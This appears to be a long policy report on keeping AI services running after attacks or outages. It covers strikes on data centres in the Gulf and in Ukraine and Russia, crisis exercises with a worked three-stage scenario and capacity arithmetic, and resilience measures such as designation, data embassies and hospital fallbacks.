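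The presence of American forces in both host countries did not stop Iran from repeatedly striking Amazon's facilities. Iran said it attacked them because Amazon works for the American military, so the connection with American power may have attracted the strikes. The cyber strategy came out five days after the first strike and mainly concerns hackers, so it had little chance of preventing the strikes.

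Throughout Iran's attacks, American nuclear policy mentioned the civilian infrastructure of "partners", which on a plain reading includes the UAE and Bahrain. Iran evidently didn't believe that a few bombed data centres would count as an extreme circumstance that could justify a nuclear response, and the United States didn't treat them as one.

The case is still a poor test of deterrence, because Iran had no assurance that holding back would spare it. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when it struck. A state at peace with the United States would have far more to lose by attacking.

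Most of the roughly 30 sites on the Iranian list have no reported damage, nor does Stargate UAE, which Iran threatened in April. American threats might explain some of this, but so might air defences, a shortage of missiles, or a wish to keep Stargate intact so that Iran can use the threat of striking it to deter attacks on its own power plants. Outside observers cannot tell which of these explanations apply.

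### Did Ukraine's retaliation change what Russia attacked?

Ukraine's campaign comes closer to a fair test of whether threatening retaliation deters attacks. Russia knew who was attacking, and after 8 October it also knew that President Zelensky had said Ukraine responds in kind. The strikes that followed made the threat believable. Russia still claimed three more hits on Ukrainian data centres in late November and early December.

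Retaliation didn't make Russia stop. It may have made Russia attack less often, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Russia had damaged at least six data centres by 12 October, and Russian officials and newspapers made three later claims, covering more than seven weeks. Counts of damaged sites and of claims aren't directly comparable. The apparent decline could also be due to Russia running short of good targets, or to journalists losing interest after the first month.

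Here too, Russia had little assurance that restraint would spare it from attack, because Ukraine was also striking Russian oil facilities and warehouses and would have continued whatever Russia did to data centres. Moscow may have cared less about Yandex's losses than about the military value it saw in hitting Ukrainian communications.

Russia's own threats didn't deter attacks either. Its doctrine lists a "massive launch" of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border among the conditions that could allow nuclear use. Ukraine had sent large waves of drones across that border many times, and in October it burned three Yandex sites without a nuclear reply. The doctrine leaves the decision to the president, so the lack of a nuclear reply doesn't show that it is a bluff, but Ukraine clearly didn't expect meeting the condition to trigger one automatically.

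Both campaigns took place in wars that had begun for other reasons, so they provide very little evidence about whether a threat would stop a peacetime attack on an AI provider, which is what most declared policies try to prevent. The absence of such attacks doesn't prove much either. In the four years since ChatGPT's launch, no state is publicly known to have kept a major AI provider offline for days in peacetime. But even if the chance of this happening were 50% a year, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance of four years without it. Any government that has been deterred by threats also has no reason to admit it. Volt Typhoon has caused no known outage in American utilities, which could be because China fears the response or because it is saving its access for a war.

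## Exercises and red teams for the loss of AI services

If hackers took a large AI provider offline for a week, officials and companies would have to make most of their decisions before anyone knew the cause. They can practise for this with red teams, tabletop exercises and live failover drills, but each misses something important.

### What each method tests and misses

A skilled red team usually breaks in somewhere, so it is more useful to learn whether the defenders notice and react. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that its red team had got into both organisations it tested (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). A water facility quickly isolated the intruders, but a government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. Red teams normally stop before they do damage, so their tests can't show how customers would cope without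 the service.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-led red teams for AI developers. Intelligence agencies would try to get into a developer's training data and computers, and specialist firms would then test whether someone with that access could corrupt a model. The firms would work on isolated copies to avoid harming models in use. In the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, standards for top-quality red-teaming came second among the most cost-effective improvements to AI security, and incident response plans came third. Some of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from such standards.

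A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials and companies work through a simulated crisis. It tests who makes each decision and whom they call, and it can reveal that two organisations are counting on the same backup. But nobody checks the technical claims. If a hospital manager says "we'd switch to our second supplier", the discussion moves on, even if the switch would take three weeks.

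A live failover drill would expose that mistake quickly, because the operator switches off a real system to see whether the backup takes over. But operators don't like risking their customers' service, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes real chances to practise as "few and far between". Engineers also choose which failure to rehearse, and Yandex had regularly practised losing one data centre before Ukraine hit three.

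### The American AI exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). They met at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, and OpenAI and Nvidia took part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

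CISA then drafted a playbook and tested it in a second exercise, with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, mainly to improve how companies and governments share information and work together after an incident. The agency published the finished playbook, which is voluntary, in January 2025. It would help in the first hours of a national outage, when each company can see only part of the problem, but it doesn't settle which customers should get the remaining capacity.

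### The closest exercises since then

There seems to be no public account of an exercise in which a whole country loses a major AI service, though a government may have held one in secret.

The exercise closest to this subject is "AI Interrupted", a three-hour online tabletop exercise scheduled for April and June 2026 by the Global Resilience Federation, a non-profit that helps companies share information about threats. The federation's *Operational Resilience Series* invites leaders in security, risk and operations to find out where their organisations depend on AI and to test their "minimum viable service levels", the least they must keep providing in a crisis. Holland & Knight, a law firm that helped lead the April session, describes similar aims in *AI Interrupted* (2026). The federation doesn't appear to have published any findings, and the exercise seems designed to help each organisation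 with its own plans rather than to decide how a country should share scarce capacity.

Financial firms have done more to rehearse the loss of a shared supplier. The American trade association SIFMA (2026) reports that about 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, public agencies and other organisations took part in its Quantum Dawn VIII exercise in November 2025. In the scenario, a hurricane flooded large data centres in New Jersey, someone cut a transatlantic cable, and ransomware disabled a clearing house that settles trades. A state then claimed responsibility on social media for cutting the cable and for the ransomware, but it was unclear whether the claim was true.

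Nearly two-thirds of participants in the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. But in SIFMA's *Inside Quantum Dawn VIII*, Andrew Retrum, a consultant who helped run the exercise, says that two-thirds had never tested the loss of an undersea cable or weren't sure whether they had. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in ten were highly confident without knowing of any test of that part of the scenario.

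British regulators started later on AI. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee noted that they ran no cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). By April, the Bank of England was testing for "herding", in which AI could worsen a market fall by leading many traders to sell at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). The same month, it launched a voluntary stress test in which a cloud provider and other suppliers fail, with findings due in summer 2027 (Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*). This second test is more relevant to the loss of an AI service because many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies.

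The big government exercises have concentrated on industries other than AI. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) describes an exercise with more than 2,200 participants. In its scenario, attackers exploited badly configured cloud systems at food companies, food deliveries slowed, and shops couldn't take payments. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* reports that CISA planned a tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, again without touching live systems.

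The European Union's June 2026 cyber exercise simulated attacks on ports and railways and had more than 5,000 participants (ENISA, *Cyber Europe 2026*, 2026). In Locked Shields, NATO's best-known cyber exercise, national teams defend an invented country's networks against a live red team. The exercise mostly involves power, communications and military systems.

In crisis games about AI, the AI is usually a weapon or out of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three games in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers. In the games, criminals were using a fictional, government-backed model for cyberattacks. The players lost time arguing about whether this was a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold, and they had to rely on what the model's developer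 chose to tell them. Both problems would probably arise in an AI outage too.

In RAND's AGI exercises, players act as the US president's top security advisers during a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a game that began with ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might be losing control of its system and later included signs of foreign interference.

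### A three-stage exercise

A country could combine parts of these exercises to rehearse losing an AI service. A one-day version for the United States would include players from three AI providers, a hospital group, a bank, a state benefits office, CISA, the intelligence agencies and the White House. In the first stage, one provider fails. In the second, its users switch to the other two and overload them. In the third, the players receive evidence that a hostile state may be responsible.

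| Stage | Decision | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| One | Restart at once, or save the evidence first | The failed provider |
| One | Switch to another supplier or to manual work | Each customer |
| One | Treat the failure as a national incident | The White House, advised by CISA |
| Two | Choose who is served first | The surviving providers, unless emergency law lets the government overrule them |
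| Two | Move research chips to customer service | The surviving providers |
| Three | Warn other providers | CISA and the intelligence agencies |
| Three | Blame a state, and respond | The president |
| Three | Reconnect to the restored service | Each customer |

In stage one, the largest AI provider's service stops responding at nine in the morning. Its engineers could restart everything from a clean copy within two hours, but this might erase traces of an intruder. Saving those traces first would take another four hours. The engineers have no evidence of an attack, so they will probably restart without saving the traces, which the president may need in stage three.

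Customers have to decide whether to wait or switch suppliers. The organisers should require at least one customer to move a real but harmless task to its second supplier during the session, to avoid the usual weakness of tabletops. The government players should agree on a threshold before the exercise starts, such as any outage that stops emergency services or lasts more than 12 hours, so that they don't repeat the European ministers' argument.

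In stage two, the largest of the three providers fails. The providers carry 50%, 30% and 20% of national demand, and each normally runs at 80% of capacity. If total demand is 100 units, the two remaining providers have capacities of 37.5 and 25 units, which leaves them 7.5 and 5 units to spare. They can absorb 12.5 of the 50 displaced units, so 37.5% of national demand goes unserved.

| Provider that fails | Demand displaced | Spare capacity at the others | Demand unserved |
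|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Second | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Smallest | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In general, if the failed provider serves a share s of demand and all the providers run at a share u of capacity, the unserved share is 1 − (1 − s)/u, or zero if that is negative. The country could lose its largest provider without any shortage only if all three normally ran at 50% of capacity or less. These figures also assume that users don't retry failed requests. Software that keeps resending them would make the overload worse.

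Someone then has to choose who is served first. Suppose 5% of each provider's demand comes from essential users such as hospitals and ambulance services.

| Rule | Survivors' existing customers | Failed provider's essential users | Failed provider's other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers first | 100% served | 25% | 25% |
| Equal shares for everyone | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Existing customers, then essential users | 100% | 100% | 21% |

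The first rule is the likely default, because the surviving providers have contracts with their own customers. It would leave a hospital with a quarter of the service it needs while people elsewhere use AI for trivial tasks. The third rule would fix this by serving displaced essential users in full. They need only 2.5 of the 12.5 spare units, so other displaced users would still get 21% of the service they need, down from 25%.

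Moving a failed provider's essential users to the surviving providers works only if few users count as essential. If they account for more than a quarter of the failed provider's demand, they no longer fit into the spare capacity, and the surviving providers have to cut off some of their own customers. Banks, newspapers and defence contractors could all reasonably claim to be essential, so the government should draw up the list of essential users before a crisis. The exercise should test whether providers can match the names on the list to real accounts.

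American emergency officials can already get priority for their telephone calls when lines are crowded. It is harder for an AI provider to prioritize urgent requests, because one hospital account may be used for both drug checks and canteen menu planning.

The surviving providers could also shift computing from research to customers. If they split their computing evenly between research and inference, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, they would have 62.5 units of research capacity, and moving 60% of it to customers would cover the whole shortage. That assumes the research chips can run the same models equally well. The switch would also delay research in a competitive market, and the failed provider might recover an hour later. This would be a hard decision for a chief executive, which is a good reason to include one in the exercise.

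In stage three, set on the second day of the scenario, the failed provider finds an unfamiliar program in its network. A group linked to a foreign state claims responsibility online. American intelligence agencies have moderate confidence that the state was involved, but the provider's engineers point out that they installed a faulty update on the morning of the failure.

A similar uncertainty arose in November 2026, when a week of connectivity problems alarmed Americans and the Trump administration tried to calm them. Brest (2026) wrote in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* that an outage and an attack can look the same at first.

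The players can act before they settle the cause. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses the term "no-regret" for government capabilities that help without backfiring, and the idea also applies to decisions. Warning the other two providers and checking their networks for the same program makes sense whether the failure was an attack or an accident. Publicly blaming the state would be a mistake if the update was the cause, and a military response could be disastrous. Once the provider is back, customers face a similar problem in deciding when to reconnect. Reconnecting too early could let the intruder in, and waiting too long prolongs the harm.

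At the end of the exercise, the controllers could toss a coin to decide whether the loss of service was an attack or an accident, then ask the players to defend their decisions in light of the result. This would discourage players from treating the exercise as a puzzle with a hidden answer, since in real crises there is often no answer for months.

### Do exercises only rehearse what planners expect?

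Exercise scenarios tend to leave out whatever their planners haven't thought of. Retrum, who has worked on four Quantum Dawn exercises, says that the event you plan for is never the one that happens. The 2023 exercise, for example, simulated an outage at a cloud-hosted supplier, and SIFMA found that 80% of firms said their plans could account for outages of 24 hours or more. When Iran struck Amazon's sites less than three years later, two availability zones were down for more than 24 hours, and Amazon was still replacing equipment after six months.

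Quantum Dawn VIII is better evidence for the other side. It took place less than four months before those strikes and didn't include drones, but it did have several damaged data centres, staff who couldn't reach their offices and a hostile state. A bank that had worked out how to operate without its New Jersey sites would have learned much of what it needed to survive a bombing. The exercise also showed that many firms had never tested the loss of a cable, a weakness that Iran later threatened to exploit in the Gulf. Exercises seem most useful when planners concentrate more on what would stop working than on predicting the cause.

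In a July 2026 war game, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers of another Taiwan exercise warned that Washington must prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting a war (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Neither exercise appears to have made an AI service the main target.

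### Does anyone act on the findings?

The evidence is mixed. The Bank of England said its 2018 exercise showed that firms and authorities had carried out the recommendations of the previous one, though the Bank was partly judging its own work (Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019)). Its separate simulated attacks on financial firms still reveal basic failings, according to ISMS.online's *UK financial services firms are still failing the basics, the BoE warns*.

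In the United States, CISA produced its AI playbook within seven months of the first tabletop exercise. SIFMA and its partners published new guidance on reconnecting to a hacked firm in December 2025, a month after Quantum Dawn VIII, though they had probably begun writing it before the exercise. Both results are documents, which are much easier to produce than spare computers or trained staff. CISA had also wanted to study how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as health care, but a partial government shutdown halted the work in early 2026.

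Real disasters may be more persuasive than exercises. Steve Byron of SIFMA says that financial firms had trouble during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 because their data centres were close together, and that they later spread them across the country. He worries that the move to cloud computing could concentrate data centres again.

Vague findings are also easy to ignore. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments make little use of AI crisis scenarios because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. "Improve coordination with AI providers" has no deadline and no test. A more useful finding would be "By June, CISA can reach the engineer on duty at each of the three largest providers within 15 minutes, at any hour", which the organisers of the next exercise could check by phoning each provider at three in the morning.

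## How countries keep AI services running after an attack

A hospital may learn from an exercise that it has no second AI supplier, but someone then has to pay for one. Governments and companies can choose among six main measures, which differ in cost and in the kinds of attack they help with.

| Measure | Helps most against | Does little against | Cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal designation | Neglect by owners, slow reporting | The attack itself | Low | Operators, then their customers |
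| Physical protection | Intruders, a few drones | Hackers, a long bombardment | High | Owners, and the state for air defence |
| Dispersal | Loss of one site | Faulty software that every site runs | High | Owners |
| Copies abroad | Permanent loss of data | Cut cables | Low for data, high for a running service | Governments and customers |
| Spare capacity | Loss of a site or a provider | Faults in a shared supplier | Very high | Providers, then their customers |
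| Fallbacks | Loss of the service for any reason | Slower or poorer work | Low to moderate | Each organisation |

### Designation in Britain

In September 2024 Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* promised that ministers would support the industry during critical incidents. But the law firm CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”* pointed out at the time that a designation can leave the law unchanged. Eighteen months later, the UK government's policy paper *Data centres* acknowledged that the industry still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

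The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centre operators to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, manage risks to their systems, and limit the effects of any incident. It covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Ten racks of AI chips would be enough to reach the lower threshold. Ofcom could enter buildings, interview staff and impose daily fines. Sites that the intelligence agencies run, or that handle secret government data, are exempt.

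Operators would also have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reporting duty in the policy paper covers near misses, which might give investigators an early sign that someone is probing several companies at once. After the fuller report, operators would have to tell the customers whom the incident had probably harmed. Those customers may doubt the message, because a real warning to change a password looks much like a fraudulent one. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults said they had doubted whether a message they received was genuine.

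The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December. Even after it passes, ministers will need further legislation to bring the data centre duties into force.

These duties cover the building, power, cooling and security, but not the AI model running inside. The network fault that took ChatGPT down in July 2026 damaged no data centre, and a similar failure in Britain might not count as a data centre incident. The bill's separate rules for digital services such as cloud computing may cover some AI services.

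The government has since taken more interest in AI itself. An amendment of 19 October would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A week earlier, the AI minister announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers seem mostly worried about AI that misbehaves or helps hackers, and none of these plans clearly requires a company to keep its chatbot available.

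A megawatt threshold also misses small but important sites. In August Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom include a data centre of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). That would work better for a small data centre that runs a region's ambulance dispatch, although its owner would find it harder to predict whether the rules applied.

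Singapore passed a law in October that will require about two-thirds of its 70 data centres to have licences, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Operators can be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

### The EU's rules for finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and test their systems. If a supplier supports a critical function, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier without interrupting the function. A rented AI model counts as a technology service, so a bank that uses one to approve payments has to plan for losing it.

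European regulators also supervise the suppliers on which the financial industry depends most. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is €1 million a day. Regulators can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier.

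The financial industry's rules come closest, among the British, European and American rules, to covering AI services themselves. But they apply only to that industry, and a bank's exit plan may assume it has months to change supplier.

### The American gap

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for it. Data centres are not among them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

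Researchers at a Washington think tank write that data centres are not one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. They want President Trump to create a seventeenth sector for the largest AI sites. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, appears to disagree, writing that the memorandum behind the 16 sectors designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure. Both accounts can be right if data centres fall under existing sectors, such as information technology, without having their own.

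The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would use it to pass on warnings about threats to AI, as banks and utilities already do through their own centres. The plan set no opening date, and it is unclear whether the centre is operating. The centre would not oblige anyone to keep an AI service running. Companies may also hesitate to share warnings, because the law that protects them from liability for doing so lapsed in September 2025 and Congress revived it only until 30 September 2026.

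The United States has no separate designation for AI services either. Government purchasing rules let a federal agency require backup arrangements from its cloud provider, but those rules don't cover a private hospital that rents the same model.

### Walls, nets and air defences

Physical protection ranges from fences and staff checks to bunkers and missile batteries. The cheaper measures guard against the more likely attackers. The American Security Project expects Americans, rather than foreign agents, to carry out most physical attacks on US data centres. It also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI site.

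Protecting data centres from an army is much harder. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are costly and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. A bunker can protect the chips, but they still need electricity and cooling from outside.

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend an extra $2 billion or more by 2030 on cyber and physical defences for its AI sites, compared with at least $500 billion on more computing. These figures are rough and based on a property adviser's price guide and a consultancy's forecast. The $2 billion might pay for guards, barriers and better computer security, but it would not defend the country's data centres from air attack, since one Patriot air defence battery with its missiles costs about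 $1 billion.

### Dispersal and spare capacity

Spreading data centres across several sites limits what one strike can destroy, provided that the sites don't share a weakness. In July 2022, two separate data centres serving the same NHS trust failed in the same heatwave, so neither could back up the other. Three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology.

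The AI industry, however, is mostly concentrating its computing in very large sites. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, list planned American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts. Britain's data centres have a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The British government wants 6 gigawatts by 2030 and has chosen five growth zones, each able to support more than 500 megawatts. A single 500-megawatt site would equal a quarter of Britain's present capacity, or a twelfth of the 2030 target.

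Dispersed sites can keep a service running only if the remaining sites have enough spare capacity to take on the extra work, and spare capacity is expensive. According to the American Security Project, full protection against faults means duplicating everything, including the AI chips. It also reports that only about 1% of American data centre space is available, and that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May. In Britain, the electricity for a duplicate site would cost four times as much as in the United States.

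A government could spend less on backup capacity by protecting only the users who need it most. If hospitals, emergency services and other essential users account for 5% of demand, a reserve for them adds about 5% to the necessary hardware, compared with 100% for a full duplicate. Researchers could use the reserve's chips on ordinary days, under a contract that lets essential users take them over within an hour.

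### Estonia's data embassy

Copying data abroad protects it from an enemy who can reach every building in the country. Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017 to set up what both countries call a data embassy. Estonia owns the servers and keeps them in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg government. Under the treaty, Luxembourg's officials can't search or seize the data, or enter the data embassy without Estonia's permission. An ordinary rental contract couldn't give Estonia that protection, because a private landlord has to obey the local courts.

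Estonia first chose ten databases for the site in Luxembourg, including the population, land and business registers and the treasury's accounts. It designed the site to run essential systems as well as store them. If an attack destroyed the servers in Tallinn, officials could use the systems in Luxembourg, even from exile, to check who owned a house or was entitled to a pension.

A remote copy has limits. If someone cuts the cables out of Estonia, people there can't reach the copy in Luxembourg. If a hacker quietly alters the population register, the next update copies the false entries to Luxembourg, so officials also need older copies that nobody can change.

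An AI model is easier to copy than to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single hard drive, but answering a whole country's questions could take thousands of chips. A data embassy for AI would therefore need a contract for computing abroad as well as a treaty protecting the files. Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target, which matters more for a secret commercial model than for one that anybody can download.

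### Ukraine's move in 2022

Ukraine had to move government data abroad quickly, something Estonia had spent years planning for. Ukrainian law required important government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the rules on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met the Ukrainian ambassador in London and drew up a list of the most urgent records, such as those for population, land and tax.

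Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Ukraine through Poland. Ukrainian staff copied data onto them, and Amazon loaded it into its cloud outside Ukraine. By the end of 2022 the company said it had helped to move more than 10,000 terabytes from ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft also moved government systems. In June 2022 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

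The move cost Ukraine little at first because the companies donated much of the help. Microsoft valued its free technology support at $107 million by June 2022. Another country can't count on similar donations, especially if several countries need help in the same week or its enemy is a large customer of the same companies.

Ukraine's success also depended on the change in the law. If parliament had waited two more weeks, officials might have had to choose between breaking the rules and leaving the records within range of Russian missiles. A government can avoid that choice by deciding in peacetime which records may leave the country, who can give the order and which country will accept them.

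### The case for keeping data at home

Governments have good reasons to want data inside their borders. Foreign courts or intelligence services may gain access to anything stored on their territory. Storing data outside the United States doesn't fully protect it from American authorities, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets them demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. A foreign government can also cut off access, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A backup in a third country would not have helped in that case.

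Encryption reduces the risk of snooping if only the state holds the keys. But the state then needs copies of the keys in more than one place, or a strike on one office could make every foreign backup unreadable. Encryption is less useful for a running service, because ordinary software has to decrypt the data before working on it.

Some British politicians want less reliance on foreign technology. In June the House of Commons voted on an amendment that would have required ministers to publish a strategy for reducing the risks of this reliance, partly by supporting domestic technology. It lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

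A country can keep one working copy of its records at home and another abroad. The strikes on Russia and the Gulf showed the danger of laws that forbid the copy abroad. A law that requires a copy at home but allows others abroad gives a government most of the control it wants without leaving all its records within reach of the same drones. For military secrets, a government might still reasonably decide that the risk of theft abroad is worse than the risk of loss.

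### Building frontier AI overseas

The most advanced AI sites raise a different problem, because an American company that builds one abroad is moving its main operation there rather than a spare copy. Brookings identifies four risks:

- Spies or insiders could steal a model or sabotage its development.
- The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates.
- The United States could come to depend on the site, which would give the host leverage in a dispute.
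- An enemy could attack the building, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its safety.

Brookings doesn't rank these risks, but it plans further papers to assess them. The project's funder is Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world.

The risks depend on what a site does. Inference benefits from being near its users, but training can happen almost anywhere, so a company has less technical reason to train models in an exposed place. It may still train them abroad for cheap energy, quick permits or a Gulf investor's money.

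An enemy might prefer capturing a site to destroying it. Vogt and Kollars point out that new data centres in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to seize territory far from Taipei. Concrete and air defences would not help if China used political pressure instead. They find an attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but think that in a regional war China might press the Malaysian government to deny American companies the use of their data centres in Johor.

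No legal framework defines what the American government owes a privately owned AI site abroad, according to the American Security Project. Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the big American cloud companies in the Gulf can't reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't recur. It would be sensible for a host country to include a clause in the original deal that reserves some computing for its own hospitals and ministries in an emergency, and to have a second site outside the region.

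### A hospital without its AI service

All these measures can fail, so organisations need fallbacks that work without the main service. In CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, Grant Geyer of Claroty, a company that sells protection for such systems, advises leaders to decide what must keep running, what can run less well and what cannot fail. Leaders can follow this advice without buying anything.

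Suppose a hospital uses a rented model to summarise patients' records, draft discharge letters, check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and answer questions about parking. If the service fails, the hospital has to keep checking prescriptions, but doctors can write their own letters and the parking questions can wait.

The hospital could run a smaller open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, on its own computers. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one high-end graphics card, with some room for the text it is working on. It would probably be worse than the rented model at difficult cases, and slower when many people used it at once.

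The hospital has to check whether its local machine is fast enough. If staff send 6,000 requests in the busiest hour and the average answer is 400 tokens, they need about 670 tokens a second. A machine that produces 200 tokens a second can handle at most 30% of the requests, and fewer once the time it needs to read the records is included. The hospital must either buy more machines or decide before an attack which requests to keep answering.

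Staff have to do most of the work before the emergency. They have to download the model and test it on old cases with known answers. They need a current list of drugs and interactions on the hospital's own network, and local copies of the patients' records. The machine needs backup power. Staff must also be able to log in without the cloud, or they could be locked out of a working model. A pharmacist should check samples of the fallback model's answers, because two models can share a fault.

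If the local model fails as well, the hospital returns to paper. It needs printed forms and drug charts, and enough people who remember how to use them. A pharmacist who has not checked a prescription without AI in three years will be slow and may miss errors. The hospital could schedule one shift a month without AI, starting with low-risk work. It could also test the local model by switching a real ward to it.

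Returning to normal takes time too. If staff make ten handwritten entries a day for each of 500 patients, three days on paper produce 15,000 entries. Typing them into the computer at a minute each takes 250 hours. Until that is done, the computer's records are out of date, and a doctor who relies on them could give a patient the same drug twice.

### A ministry with too few staff

Some offices can't return to manual work because they no longer have enough trained staff. Suppose a benefits ministry uses AI to process 10,000 claims a day. A trained person takes 20 minutes per claim and can finish 24 a day, so replacing the AI would take about 417 people. If the ministry has only 60, they can process 1,440 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 8,560 a day.

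A simple rule can reduce the backlog more than a second AI model here. If 80% of the claims are renewals, the ministry can pay those claimants the same amount as last month and correct any mistakes later. That leaves 2,000 new claims a day for the 60 staff, and the backlog grows by only 560 a day. After five working days, the backlog is 2,800 claims instead of 42,800.

The ministry also has to prepare to pay claimants without the AI system. It needs legal authority to pay without a fresh assessment, a recent payment list stored outside the system, and a bank that will accept the file. Some claimants will get too much and a few fraudsters will benefit, but for a week or two that is probably better than leaving thousands of families without money.

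### Who should pay

One argument for public spending on protection is that a data centre's owner doesn't bear all the losses from an attack. As NotPetya showed, a victim's customers can lose more than the victim itself. Suppose a successful attack would cost the owner $200 million and its customers $800 million, and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $4 million a year for the owner and $20 million a year for the owner and customers combined. Protection that prevents the attack and costs $10 million a year is therefore worth buying for society, but not for the owner.

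This doesn't prove that taxpayers should buy it, because a government could instead require the owner to spend the $10 million. The owner would pass much of that cost on to the customers who benefit. A company as rich as Amazon can afford fences without public money. Subsidies could also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, since they would keep the profits while the public covered part of the risk. The objection that protection subsidises rich firms is therefore strong for anything a firm can buy itself.

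It is weaker for air defence, which companies can't lawfully or practically provide, and for fallbacks in public hospitals, which have less money than their suppliers. A very strict rule may also drive companies abroad, leaving a country more dependent on foreign sites. Britain's voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October, already gives "strategic" data centres quicker access to the grid if they meet tests on matters such as the environment and skills, according to Clark and colleagues. The government could add a test that requires a reserve for essential users, rewarding companies for resilience with a faster connection instead of cash.

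The second objection is that drones are cheaper than defences. If a drone costs $50,000 and an interceptor $500,000, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker on each shot. One shot is still worth firing if it prevents $200 million of damage to a building. Stopping 100 drones would also be worth it, at $50 million. But stopping 1,000 would cost $500 million, which is more than the damage prevented, while the attacker would have spent $50 million.

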